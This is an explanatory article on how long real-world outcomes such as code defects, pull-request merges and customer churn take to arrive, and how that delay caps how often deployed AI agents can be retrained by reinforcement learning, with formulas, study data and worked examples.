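# How delayed real-world outcomes limit the speed at which AI agents learn from deployment

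## How an agent is trained on the results of its own work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. The model reads an instruction, takes an action such as running a command or searching a database, reads the output, and continues until it finishes or runs out of turns. Companies use agents to write software and to answer customers. Most agents do not learn from this work. According to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, developers usually train an agent, freeze it at release, and train it again only after its performance has dropped. A few companies now train their agents instead on what happens after real users receive the work. Some of those results take months to appear, and the agent cannot be trained on them until they do.

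The training method is reinforcement learning. A developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that the behaviour that led to high scores becomes more frequent. The agent's policy is the probability it gives each action in each situation. The model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine the policy, so changing the weights changes the agent's behaviour. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that an operator can deploy.

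A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions and observations. For a plain chatbot, this is usually one prompt and one response. For an agent, it is a chain of exchanges between the model, its tools and its surroundings. *Agent-R1* (2025) points out that the training program has to preserve the order of observation, action and feedback so that it can replay the chain later.

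The reward is the number that a rollout earns, and the choice of how to compute it shapes what the agent learns. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example from a code-completion product. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show nothing whenever it estimates the chance of acceptance to be below 25%.

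A verifiable reward is one that a program computes soon after the rollout ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical cases: unit tests for code, proof checkers for logic, symbolic checks for mathematics, and wins or losses in games. For agents, the check often examines the final state of the environment. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the rollout scores 1 if that state passes the tests and 0 if it fails, however the agent got there. Such a check gives the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost, which is why *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. Many tasks are hard to make verifiable. Even in programming, where the method does well, a change can pass weak tests and still be wrong. The outcome (the result the user or business cares about) is code that stays free of defects, and a test suite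 measures only part of that.

### From rewards to new weights

Most current methods of reinforcement learning for language models descend from one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights, and J(θ) is the average reward an agent with those weights earns. The symbol ∇ with the subscript θ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. The left side is therefore the change in the weights that most improves the average reward, which is what the developer wants.

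On the right, τ (tau) is one rollout of T steps and R(τ) is its reward. At step t the agent is in situation s<sub>t</sub>, which for a language model means everything it has read and written so far, and it takes action a<sub>t</sub>. π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the policy gave that action in that situation. 𝔼 with its subscript denotes the average over rollouts, weighted by how often the current policy produces them.

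The training program collects a batch of rollouts. For each one, it computes the change in the weights that would make the rollout's actions more probable, then multiplies that change by the rollout's reward. It averages the results and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the average.

This works without a model of how customers or servers will behave. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. The developer only needs to observe the environment's responses and record the reward. However, the reward R(τ) does not drop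 out, so a rollout cannot be included in the average until its reward is known.

The subscript under the 𝔼 also means that the rollouts must come from the policy being updated, which makes them on-policy data. To see why this matters, suppose an agent can either write a test before changing some code or change the code directly. Writing the test first gets an average reward of 0.6, and changing the code directly gets 0.5. The current policy writes the test first with probability p = 0.8, and p is the only weight. In the formula, each rollout with a test contributes 0.6/p and each rollout without one contributes −0.5/(1 − p). Since 80% of the policy's own rollouts include a test and 20% don't, the average contribution is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is positive, so training raises p, as it should.

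If the rollouts come from an older checkpoint that wrote the test first only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5/0.2, or −0.875. Training would then push the agent away from the better habit.

To correct this error, developers can subtract the batch's average reward, here 0.55, from every score before using it. This restores the right direction in this example but gives an estimate of about 0.16 instead of 0.1. They can also multiply each contribution by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, a method Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That gives exactly 0.1 here. When the two policies differ a lot, however, the ratio can become very large and produce destructive updates, so common algorithms cap its effect. A small mismatch is normal, and Lambert describes taking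 one to four steps per batch before collecting new rollouts as common practice. How much harm a large mismatch does in real systems is a separate question, and partly an empirical one.

Collecting fresh on-policy data from a deployed agent requires releasing the new checkpoint to users and observing what it does. A popular product can produce many rollouts in a day, but their rewards may come much later.

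### One code change, from request to new checkpoint

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent, on a Monday in February, to change how the shop calculates refunds. The agent reads the code, edits four files and stops after 40 minutes. Those 40 minutes are the task duration. What follows might look like this (the times are invented, and real ones vary widely):

| Event | Time since the agent finished | What people now know |
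|---|---|---|
| The tests finish | 3 minutes | The code passes the checks that already existed |
| The programmer accepts the edit | 20 minutes | One person found it acceptable on a quick reading |
| A colleague reviews and merges it | 2 days | It survived a second, slower reading |
| A customer receives the wrong refund | 4 months | It contains a defect that everybody missed |

Feedback latency is the time from the end of the agent's work until somebody knows the outcome and can use it for training. This matches the definition in the theoretical literature. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kuang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measures the delay from the completion of a rollout until its feedback becomes observable. The latency depends on which result the developer trains on. It is three minutes for the tests and four months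 for the defect. If the code had been sound, no defect would ever have appeared, and someone would eventually have had to count its absence as success.

Once the results are in, the developer still has to use them to improve the agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the stages for a coding agent in commercial use. Software in the user's editor records how people respond, and data pipelines convert those records into rewards. The training program then computes new weights. The developers run the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, because it may have become worse in some unexpected way, and release it if they find no significant regression. The time all this takes is the turnaround time, and for that agent the whole cycle takes about five hours.

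In the refund example, an agent that trains on test results waits 40 minutes for the work, three minutes for the result and perhaps five hours for the new checkpoint. Most of that time is spent waiting for the checkpoint, and engineers can shorten it. An agent that trains on production defects waits four months for the result instead of three minutes. Faster chips can't shorten that wait, because it depends on when a customer asks for the unusual kind of refund that exposes the mistake.

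Some results also arrive much later than others outside programming. A telephone company might use an agent to answer billing complaints. A rollout is one conversation, including the agent's look-ups in the customer's account and any credit it grants. A program can check within seconds whether the credit went to the right account, and the ticket closes within a day. But the company wants the customer to stay, and it learns whether they will over months, as contracts come up for renewal. The cause of this later outcome is also harder to identify than in the coding case. Engineers can often trace a defect to the lines that caused it, but a customer who leaves may have had three conversations with the agent, a price rise and an offer from a competitor.

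Researchers encountered this kind of delay long before language-model agents. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) includes the examples of patients whose response to a treatment is unknown until they return to the clinic, and shoppers who buy something long after a series of recommendations.

### Delays of other kinds

In this field, "delay" can refer to late observations, slow actuators or late rewards. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups all three under one heading, but they affect learning differently.

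If an agent works on a database migration for nine hours and the tests then take a minute, the task duration is nine hours and the feedback latency is one minute. Long tasks reduce how often an agent can learn, since each one takes longer to produce a score. But the developer can run thousands of them in parallel on rented machines, and a faster model finishes each one sooner. Jackson and colleagues expect tasks to lengthen, with users returning only every few hours or less often. This would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a complete piece of work.

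A reward that arrives only at the end of a rollout creates a different problem. In the usual set-up, which *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states formally, the last token that the agent writes receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero. In the policy gradient above, the same R(τ) therefore multiplies every action in the rollout, useful or not. A training program can use this reward to rank a successful rollout above a failed one, but, as *TRACE* (2026) observes, it cannot identify which tool calls within the successful rollout helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It exists even when the score arrives instantly. A chess program receives its result the moment the game ends, but the result does not show which of its forty moves deserves the credit.

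In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) distinguishes sparse rewards from reward collection delays. With sparse rewards, a designer concentrates the reward in a single step because scoring each step is hard. With reward collection delays, the reward for a step is well defined but reaches the learner late. He also notes that the sparse case can be treated formally as a delay in which every reward is held back until the final step, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. A deployed agent faces both problems at once. The refund defect produces one bad score for a rollout of perhaps two hundred actions, and that score arrives after four months.

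Slow responses from the model can be confused with late rewards. An agent that takes 30 seconds to choose each action may annoy its user, and in a changing environment it may act on outdated information. Liotet proves that in such cases a longer delay lowers the best performance that any policy can reach. He writes that late rewards usually affect how fast a learning algorithm reaches its final performance, but not how good that performance is. So a company that halves its model's response time improves its product immediately, but it still waits just as long to learn whether customers renew.

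### Training while outcomes are pending

A developer does not have to stop and wait for delayed results. The agent keeps working, and the training program can change its weights every day if enough older results come in every day. Kuang and colleagues note that the delay does not disturb the rollout itself but changes what information later rollouts can use. In the notation of Howson and colleagues, if the result of rollout i takes τ<sub>i</sub> rounds to arrive, then the policy for round k + 1 can use only those rollouts for which i + τ<sub>i</sub> < k + 1. (Their τ is a length of time, unlike the τ in the policy gradient.) They analyse learners that update whenever a new result arrives and learners that let results accumulate to a threshold before updating.

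Suppose the telephone company releases a new checkpoint every week and trains on whether customers still subscribe three months after a conversation. The update in the first week of June uses conversations from early March and before, and the company has released about a dozen checkpoints since then. If the March agent often quoted the wrong cancellation fee and the June agent still does, the update helps. But if a checkpoint released in late April started granting credits too readily, the June update contains no renewal data about that fault, and the first such data arrive in late July. By then the company has released another dozen checkpoints, each of which may have inherited the fault.

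## How long the results of real work take to arrive

The telephone company waits exactly three months for each result because it chose to check subscriptions then. Most outcomes don't arrive on a fixed schedule. A wrong refund can be discovered the next morning or two years later, so the feedback latency of the refund code varies too much for a single average to describe it well.

A function F(t) can describe this spread by giving the share of eventual outcomes known by time t after the agent finishes. Suppose 20 of 100 code changes contain a defect that somebody will eventually find. If people have found 10 of the 20 after 90 days, then F(90) = 0.5 and the median delay is 90 days. F excludes the 80 sound changes because nobody will ever find a defect in them. On day 90, the developer sees 10 changes with a known defect and 90 without one, and cannot tell which 10 of those 90 are defective.

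The simplest formula for F is the exponential distribution:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

Here λ is the rate at which people discover defects that are still hidden, and m is the median delay. The formula assumes that this rate is constant, so a defect that has stayed hidden for a year is as likely to surface tomorrow as a new one. Real delays often don't fit this assumption, but the formula is a useful baseline. With a constant rate, the mean delay is 1.44 times the median, and people know three-quarters of the outcomes after twice the median delay.

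### Tests, review and merging

Test results and the user reactions that Jackson and colleagues train on arrive soonest, within minutes or hours. Review takes longer, though often not by much. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code or close. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in its curated sample were merged within six minutes of creation. Among merged requests that received a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. The records do not show whether a person or a bot merged each request, so a six-minute merge is weak evidence that anybody read the code.

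Rejections come later than merges, so early data overstate an agent's success rate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examines agents' fixes for slow software, reports a median time of 1.2 hours to merge a fix and 24.3 hours to reject one. A quarter of the rejections came within 1.6 hours, and another quarter took more than 175 hours. Suppose maintainers will eventually merge 60 of 100 fixes and reject 40. After 1.2 hours, the developer knows of 30 merges and fewer than 10 rejections, so over 75% of the known results are successes, compared with the eventual 60%.

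Some of those rejections were automatic. Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks, closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. The study includes 37 such closures, with a median duration of 209.8 hours, which mostly reflects Devin's timer rather than a human decision.

Merge times also have a long tail. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers 35,411 pull requests in nf-core, a community that maintains software for scientific data analysis. Most of the requests were by people. The median time to merge was half a day, but the mean was 8.04 days. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a mean of 0.72 days, so a minority of very slow merges accounts for most of the average. Another 603 requests were still open when the data ended.

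### What happens to the code after the merge

A merge shows that somebody accepted the change, but it takes longer to learn whether the change works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, a later fix touched one of the same files. After human annotators and a language model checked whether the later change repaired the earlier one, the share fell to 4.5%.

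Half of the fixes observed within 30 days came in the first week, but the median delay for all fixes could be longer, because the study left out any later fix. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a 90-day median, half of the fixes in the first 30 days would still arrive by day 14. The observed figure of one week is shorter than that, which points to a rush of early fixes, but it doesn't show how many come after day 30.

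In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code in 182 projects over a longer period, from May 2025 to May 2026. They estimate that, 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks for both groups, which agrees with the 30-day study. Data on complete reverts is less informative so far. Xia and Miller estimate that developers revert agent code at between 0.57 and 3.54 times the rate for human code, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves reverts out of its primary outcomes.

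Other researchers measure how long each line survives before anybody changes it for any reason. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed about 649,000 lines from their merge until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months. Their results separate Devin from agents whose work a developer supervises, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex:

| Who wrote the lines | Changed within 14 days | Changed by the end of 2025 |
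|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |

A check after two weeks would have caught only about a third of the changes the researchers eventually saw. The median delay among the changed lines was 40 days. That figure leaves out the lines that were still unchanged in December, some of which will change later, so the full median must be longer. Statisticians call these lines censored, because their lifetimes are known only to exceed the time of observation. The researchers handle them with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the rate of change at each age from the lines still under observation at that age. An unchanged line with five months of history counts for five months and then leaves the calculation, so the researchers don't have to assume it will never change.

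The difference between agent and human code also changed as the code aged. In the first 14 days, developers changed agent-written lines at 1.01 times the rate of human-written lines in the same project, so a two-week study would have found almost no difference. The ratio fell to 0.85 between day 14 and day 90, and to 0.65 after that.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the comparison under 88 combinations of measurement choices. For supervised agents, these choices changed the size of the difference but generally not its direction. For Devin, the conclusion depended on them. The researchers also note that earlier studies, which reached conflicting conclusions, observed code for periods ranging from three days to about a year.

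A changed line or a later fix doesn't necessarily mean that the original code failed. In the survival study, only 35.6% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that altered agent code were corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, at one company, the author of an AI-written pull request was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within seven days than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Most of the extra fixes probably came from people submitting more work of every kind.

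### Defects that stay hidden for years

The longest measured delays in software come from research on defect prediction. There, a model estimates at the moment of a code change whether the change will cause a defect. It learns from old changes whose defects people have since found, so it faces the same wait as a deployed agent. Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019), in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, measured that wait in ten open-source projects with between 6 and 14 years of history. They count the days from a change until somebody has reported and fixed the defect it caused:

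| Project | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 139.5 | 2,078 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Fabric8 | 5 | 40 | 153.5 | 1,110 |
| Broadleaf | 5 | 43 | 285.5 | 2,906 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Neutron | 30 | 103 | 272 | 2,079 |
| NPM | 22 | 113 | 363.5 | 2,379 |
| JGroups | 10 | 117 | 592 | 3,821 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
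| Spring-integration | 75 | 416.5 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

Later papers tend to summarize this table in one line. For example, *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) gives delays of one day to over 11 years, with medians typically close to or below 90 days. The range is right, since the longest delay is 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. The description of the medians is generous, because only four of the ten are below 90 days. Four more are between 97 and 117 days, which Cabral and colleagues count as close to 90, and the last two are 201 and 416.5 days. The summary also omits the upper quartiles. In every project, at least a quarter of the defects took more than four months to find and fix, and in three projects a quarter took more than a year and a half.

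The true delays are probably longer still. The records end around the start of 2018, so a change from 2017 could enter the table only if its defect surfaced within months. The delay can also look shorter than it was if researchers misidentify the change that introduced the defect. They look for that change by tracing the repaired lines back through the project's history. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* that this can lead to a later commit that only edited code that was already faulty. In their example, two tracing methods start from the same security fix in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and identify different commits.

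These are defects in code that people wrote before coding agents existed. The studies of agent code do not yet cover enough time to show whether its defects have the same long tail.

### Customers who can leave only on certain dates

The timing of customer churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, depends on when their contracts allow them to leave. If the telephone company's conversations are spread evenly over the contract period and dissatisfied customers leave at the next renewal, the average delay between conversation and departure is 15 days for a monthly contract and six months for an annual one, with a maximum of twelve months for the annual contract. Actual delays are longer because many people who intend to leave let a renewal or two pass first.

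For the annual customers, F(t) is then a straight line, with 8% of departures known after 30 days, a quarter after 90 and half after 180. If the company scores every conversation by whether the customer is still there after 90 days, three-quarters of the annual customers will count as successes without having had a chance to leave. Almost everything the agent learns about retention will come from the monthly customers, who may want different things. The company can avoid this by leaving each annual customer out of the training data until the renewal date has passed, but it then has to wait up to a year for some results.

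### Choosing how long to wait

When an outcome has no fixed date, the developer has to choose a waiting window, which is how long the training system waits before it labels a case with no reported problem as a success. Cabral and Minku's *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* gives the usual rule for a window of w days. If somebody finds a defect in a code change within w days, the system labels the change defective on the day of the discovery. Otherwise, the system labels the change clean on day w and trains on it, then trains on it again as defective if somebody finds a defect later.

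Cabral and colleagues chose 90 days for w partly because about half or more of the defects in most of their projects had surfaced by then. They also chose it because older data can mislead. The kinds of change that cause defects shift as a project develops, and McIntosh and Kamei had recommended training only on changes from the past 90 days. The choice is a compromise between wrong labels and old ones. Defects keep surfacing long after 90 days, and in six of the ten projects, a 90-day window would at first label most of the defective changes as clean.

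The exponential formula shows the trade-off in numbers. Take the 100 changes again, with 20 defective ones and a median delay of 90 days, and suppose that the developer releases a new checkpoint every week:

| Waiting window | Defects found | Defects labelled as successes | Apparent success rate | Releases since the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 16 | 96% | 4 |
| 90 days | 10 | 10 | 90% | 12 |
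| 180 days | 15 | 5 | 85% | 25 |
| 365 days | 19 | 1 | 81% | 52 |

The true success rate is 80%. After 30 days, the rate estimated from the labels is far too high. After a year the estimate is nearly right, but by then the developer has replaced the agent it applies to 52 times.

Training depends less on the overall success rate than on which behaviour scores better. Suppose that 10% of the agent's changes are defective when it writes a test first and 20% when it doesn't, and that the median defect takes 90 days to appear in both cases. After 30 days the developer sees about 2 defects per hundred changes with a test and 4 without. Writing a test first still scores better, so training still favours it. But the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two, and the developer needs more than five times as many changes to detect it with the same confidence.

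Delays do more harm when some failures take longer to surface than others. Suppose one way of writing code causes defects in 10% of changes, with a median delay of 15 days, and another causes them in 20%, with a median delay of 180 days. After 30 days, the first shows 7.5 defects per hundred changes and the second shows 2.2. The worse method appears to cause less than a third as many defects, so training will favour it. Its defect count overtakes the other's only after about 180 days. A short observation window therefore rewards an agent for mistakes that surface slowly, even if nobody intended this and the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

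In Cabral's table, people had found more than half of the known defects in Brackets by day 90, but fewer than half of those in Spring-integration. An agent that made the same number of mistakes in both projects would appear to do better work in Spring-integration.

The labelling rule also releases failures immediately but holds successes until the window closes. On day 30, the 100 changes have produced four failure labels and no success labels. If the developer trains on labels as they arrive, the data from the newest checkpoint contain only failures, while all the successes come from checkpoints at least 90 days old. Training could then push the agent away from whatever the new checkpoint does differently, including its improvements. The developer can prevent this by holding every label until the window closes. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for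 Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, object that this delays training unnecessarily, since some of the failures are already known.

Song and colleagues propose to shorten the wait with human inspection. When the prediction model flags a change as likely to be defective, its developer checks it immediately, and the result becomes a label. Changes predicted to be clean go through the normal waiting window. In experiments on 14 projects, this gave significantly better predictions than waiting alone, provided that people inspected enough changes and judged them accurately enough. Sending people only the most confidently flagged changes cut their effort by around half and maintained predictive performance. Human inspection does not help with defects that neither the model nor the inspector detects, which probably include many of those that take longest to surface.

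### Estimating the outcomes that have not arrived

Under a waiting window, a case with no reported failure counts as undecided until the last day and as a success afterwards. Advertising companies developed a more gradual method. They pay for an advert when somebody clicks on it but earn money only if that person later buys something, which may take weeks. If a company trains a model on yesterday's clicks and counts every click without a purchase as a failure, it will underestimate the value of its adverts. In *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle proposed jointly estimating whether a click will ever lead to a purchase and, if so, how long the purchase will take.

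The same model works for defects. Let x stand for what the developer knows about a change, such as its size and the files it touches. The model gives each change a probability p(x) that a defect will eventually surface, and a discovery rate λ(x) for the exponential delay if one does. If somebody found a defect after d days, the likelihood of that observation is

$$p(x)\,\lambda(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)d}$$

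which is the probability that a defect exists multiplied by the probability density of finding it on that day. If the change has been silent for e days, the likelihood is

$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)e}$$

The term 1 − p(x) covers changes in which no defect will ever surface, and the rest of the formula covers changes whose defect is still hidden. Training adjusts p and λ to maximize the likelihood of all the observations. Recent cases can be used from the first day because the formula accounts for their short history.

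The fitted model can then estimate the probability that a silent change contains a hidden defect, which is the second part of the expression above divided by the whole. With p = 0.2 and a 90-day median, this is 17% after 30 days, 11% after 90 days and 6% after 180. An agent's developer could use these numbers to set provisional rewards. If the reward is 1 for a sound change and 0 for a defective one, a change that has been silent for 30 days gets 0.83, and the figure rises the longer it stays silent.

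This correction is only as accurate as the assumed distribution of delays. Under an exponential distribution, the upper quartile is twice the median. In Cabral's ten projects, it is between 2.5 and 9.3 times the median. In Brackets, where the median is 15 days, the formula predicts that people will have found 98% of the defects after 90 days, but a quarter of them took more than 139 days to find. The model would therefore treat changes with no reported defects as safe much too early. Letting λ depend on x can partly correct this, because a mixture of fast and slow defects has a longer tail than either kind alone, but only if the developer can tell in advance which changes are likely to have slow defects. Annual contracts violate the assumption in another way. If a customer cannot leave until the twelfth month, staying for the first eleven is almost no evidence that they will renew, but the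 exponential model would count each of those months as evidence that they will.

The correction also fails when all the available cases are recent. Suppose a new checkpoint shows two defects per hundred changes after 30 days, where the old one showed four. It might cause defects in 10% of changes instead of 20%, with the same median delay of 90 days, or it might still cause them in 20%, with a median delay of 191 days. Both explanations fit the 30-day figure. At 90 days they predict 5.0 and 5.6 defects per hundred, which are still hard to tell apart without thousands of changes. By day 180 they predict 7.5 and 9.6.

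The first explanation is correct if the new checkpoint's defects surface as quickly as the old one's did. But the new checkpoint may make different mistakes, and people may take longer to find them. The only direct evidence of how long its defects take to surface comes from its own work, after enough time has passed.

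## How the delay caps the number of updates in a year

To find out whether an update improved an agent, a developer has to release the new checkpoint, let it work, and wait for the outcomes. Another update can correct any problems the last one introduced only after those outcomes arrive. A dependent update cycle is an update computed from the outcomes of the policy that the previous update produced.

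The stages of such a cycle run one after another. The agent works for the task duration T. The outcome becomes known after the feedback latency L. The developer then needs the turnaround time C to gather enough outcomes, train, test and release. With all three in days, the number of dependent cycles N that fit into a year is at most

$$N \le \frac{365}{T + L + C}$$

This is a maximum because real projects lose time between stages. A checkpoint may fail its tests, for instance, and never reach users.

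| What the developer trains on | T + L + C | Dependent cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions to code edits | 5 hours | 1,752 |
| Results known by the next day | 1 day | 365 |
| Results after 90 days, with a week's turnaround | 97 days | 3.8 |
| Results after a year, with a week's turnaround | 372 days | about 1 |

Jackson and colleagues report five hours per update as their fastest pace, so they would reach 1,752 updates a year only by sustaining that pace all year. Behdin and colleagues report faster cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours for the code-completion product Cursor Tab, which would allow between 4,380 and 5,840 updates a year.

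Shortening a stage helps in proportion to its share of the total. In the five-hour loop, users respond within about an hour. If the other four hours are turnaround, halving them would allow 2,920 cycles a year instead of 1,752. In the 97-day loop, halving the turnaround from 7 days to 3.5 raises the number of cycles a year only from 3.8 to 3.9. Even if training, testing and release took no time, the number would be 4.1.

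When outcomes have no fixed date, the waiting window replaces L. With a week's turnaround, a 30-day window allows 9.9 cycles a year and a 180-day window allows two. A shorter window therefore gives the developer more cycles but less accurate labels.

### Daily updates on old results

A system can release updates much more often than the formula implies if its cycles overlap. If the telephone company trains its agent every day on the renewal results that arrived that day, it makes 365 updates a year but still completes only 3.8 dependent cycles.

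Suppose the company releases a checkpoint on day 0. The 90-day results of that checkpoint's first conversations arrive on day 90, and the first checkpoint trained on them goes out on day 97. The results of the day-97 checkpoint first affect the release on day 194, and the results of the day-194 checkpoint first affect the release on day 291. The company also releases a checkpoint on each of the 96 days between day 0 and day 97, but it trains all of those on conversations that took place before day 0.

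The extra updates can even do harm. Suppose that out of every 100 customers, the agent grants credits to 10 who shouldn't get one, and each daily update corrects 2% of the excess visible in the data, or 0.2 customers. The visible excess stays at 10 for 97 days, because the data come from conversations before the first correction. By the time the effect of that correction appears, the updates have cut the number of customers who get credits by 19.4 per 100, and the agent now refuses credits to about 9 in 100 who should get one. The developer can avoid this by correcting only 0.5% a day, which removes about half of the excess in 97 days, but a single cautious update could have done the same.

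Overlapping cycles do help when the world changes. If the company released every 97 days and trained only on conversations from each release day, it would take between 97 and 194 days to respond to a change in what customers want, depending on when the change came. With daily updates, the first response comes after about 97 days. Daily updates also let the company use every day's conversations.

The effect of losing cycles depends on how many errors each cycle removes. Suppose every dependent cycle removes 1% of the agent's remaining errors. After 365 cycles, 0.99<sup>365</sup> of the errors are left, or 2.6%. To match that in four cycles, each would have to remove about 60% of the remaining errors, since 0.4<sup>4</sup> is also 2.6%. A single yearly cycle would have to remove over 97%. If each of the four cycles removed only 1%, the agent would end the year with 96% of its errors. A slow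 loop could still keep up if the additional data behind each update made its corrections large and accurate enough. Whether that is possible depends on how many updates learning needs.

### When a new model arrives before the results

Developers also replace the model underneath an agent, sometimes before they know how the old model's work turned out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. The 90-day outcomes of Opus 5's first day of work are due on 22 October, a month after Opus 5.5 launched. If people used Opus 5 at a steady rate over the 60 days before Opus 5.5, and its defects have the same 90-day median delay as in the earlier example, people would have found only about 20% of the defects by the end of them.

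This gap is common, since most providers of large language models release new ones every few months, according to Behdin and colleagues. A late outcome is still useful if the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. This is likely after a small update to a checkpoint, which leaves most of the agent's behavior unchanged, but a new model from a separate training run may make different mistakes. A company that has trained another firm's model on its own customers' results also has to repeat that training on the replacement, using records of what the old model did.

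However, a developer can improve a new model without 90-day outcomes by using better training data, more computing power, or tasks that a program scores in seconds. The formula caps only how often a developer can correct an agent using late outcomes. Whether the other sources of improvement are enough is part of a wider dispute about the speed of AI progress.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

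An early version of the idea appears in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which tried to predict when AI would transform the economy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable model and when developers could afford it. Her median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the particular numbers were still very much in flux.

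To train a model, the developer must find out whether a small change made it better or worse. Cotra defined the "effective horizon length" as the average amount of data the model must process to answer that question with a given level of confidence. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition and calls her report the earliest discussion of horizons that its writers know of. A horizon can be long because an action's consequences take a long time to appear. Other causes include rare or noisy scores, outcomes that depend heavily on chance, and rare but very important situations.

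Cotra measured the horizon in "subjective seconds", which count the model's own experience instead of clock time, so a long horizon increases the computing power that training needs. Feedback latency is different because it increases the number of days training takes. Suppose a developer wants to tell a checkpoint that makes 10% of its code changes defective from one that makes 20% defective. By the usual statistical standards, this takes about 200 changes from each. At 40 minutes per change, the 400 changes take 267 hours of work. Running 400 machines in parallel can finish that work in 40 minutes, but the defects still take months to surface.

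An example from AI Futures Project shows the same difference. If a video game takes ten hours, playing a billion games takes ten billion hours, but a million machines running in parallel could finish them in about 14 months. Founding a company takes years no matter how many attempts run in parallel, and each attempt needs real customers.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a more recent measure with a similar name. Its "time horizon" expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as an amount of human labour. METR stresses that this is not the length of time the model can work independently. It also excludes the wait for an outcome. A model could complete a task that takes a programmer a week, but defects in the work could take a year to appear.

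### The argument that real-world delay slows AI progress

The broader claim rests on four premises:

1. Beyond some point, an AI system can get better at a task only by learning from the results of its own actions.
2. For many valuable tasks, those results take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence or computing power can shorten.
3. The system has to learn in sequence, because each attempt builds on the results of the last.
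4. Nothing faster can take the place of those results.

If a task meets all four conditions, progress on it can be no faster than the dependent cycles allow. The best-known texts on the subject each support only part of this argument, and they disagree about what the delay slows down.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn from the results of their actions. An expert can rate an agent's health advice immediately, but an agent trained on those ratings never discovers good strategies that the expert undervalues. A "grounded" reward comes from the consequences of the advice, such as the user's resting heart rate and sleep, so the expert's judgment doesn't limit what the agent can discover. Many grounded rewards arrive late, and Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals over months or years.

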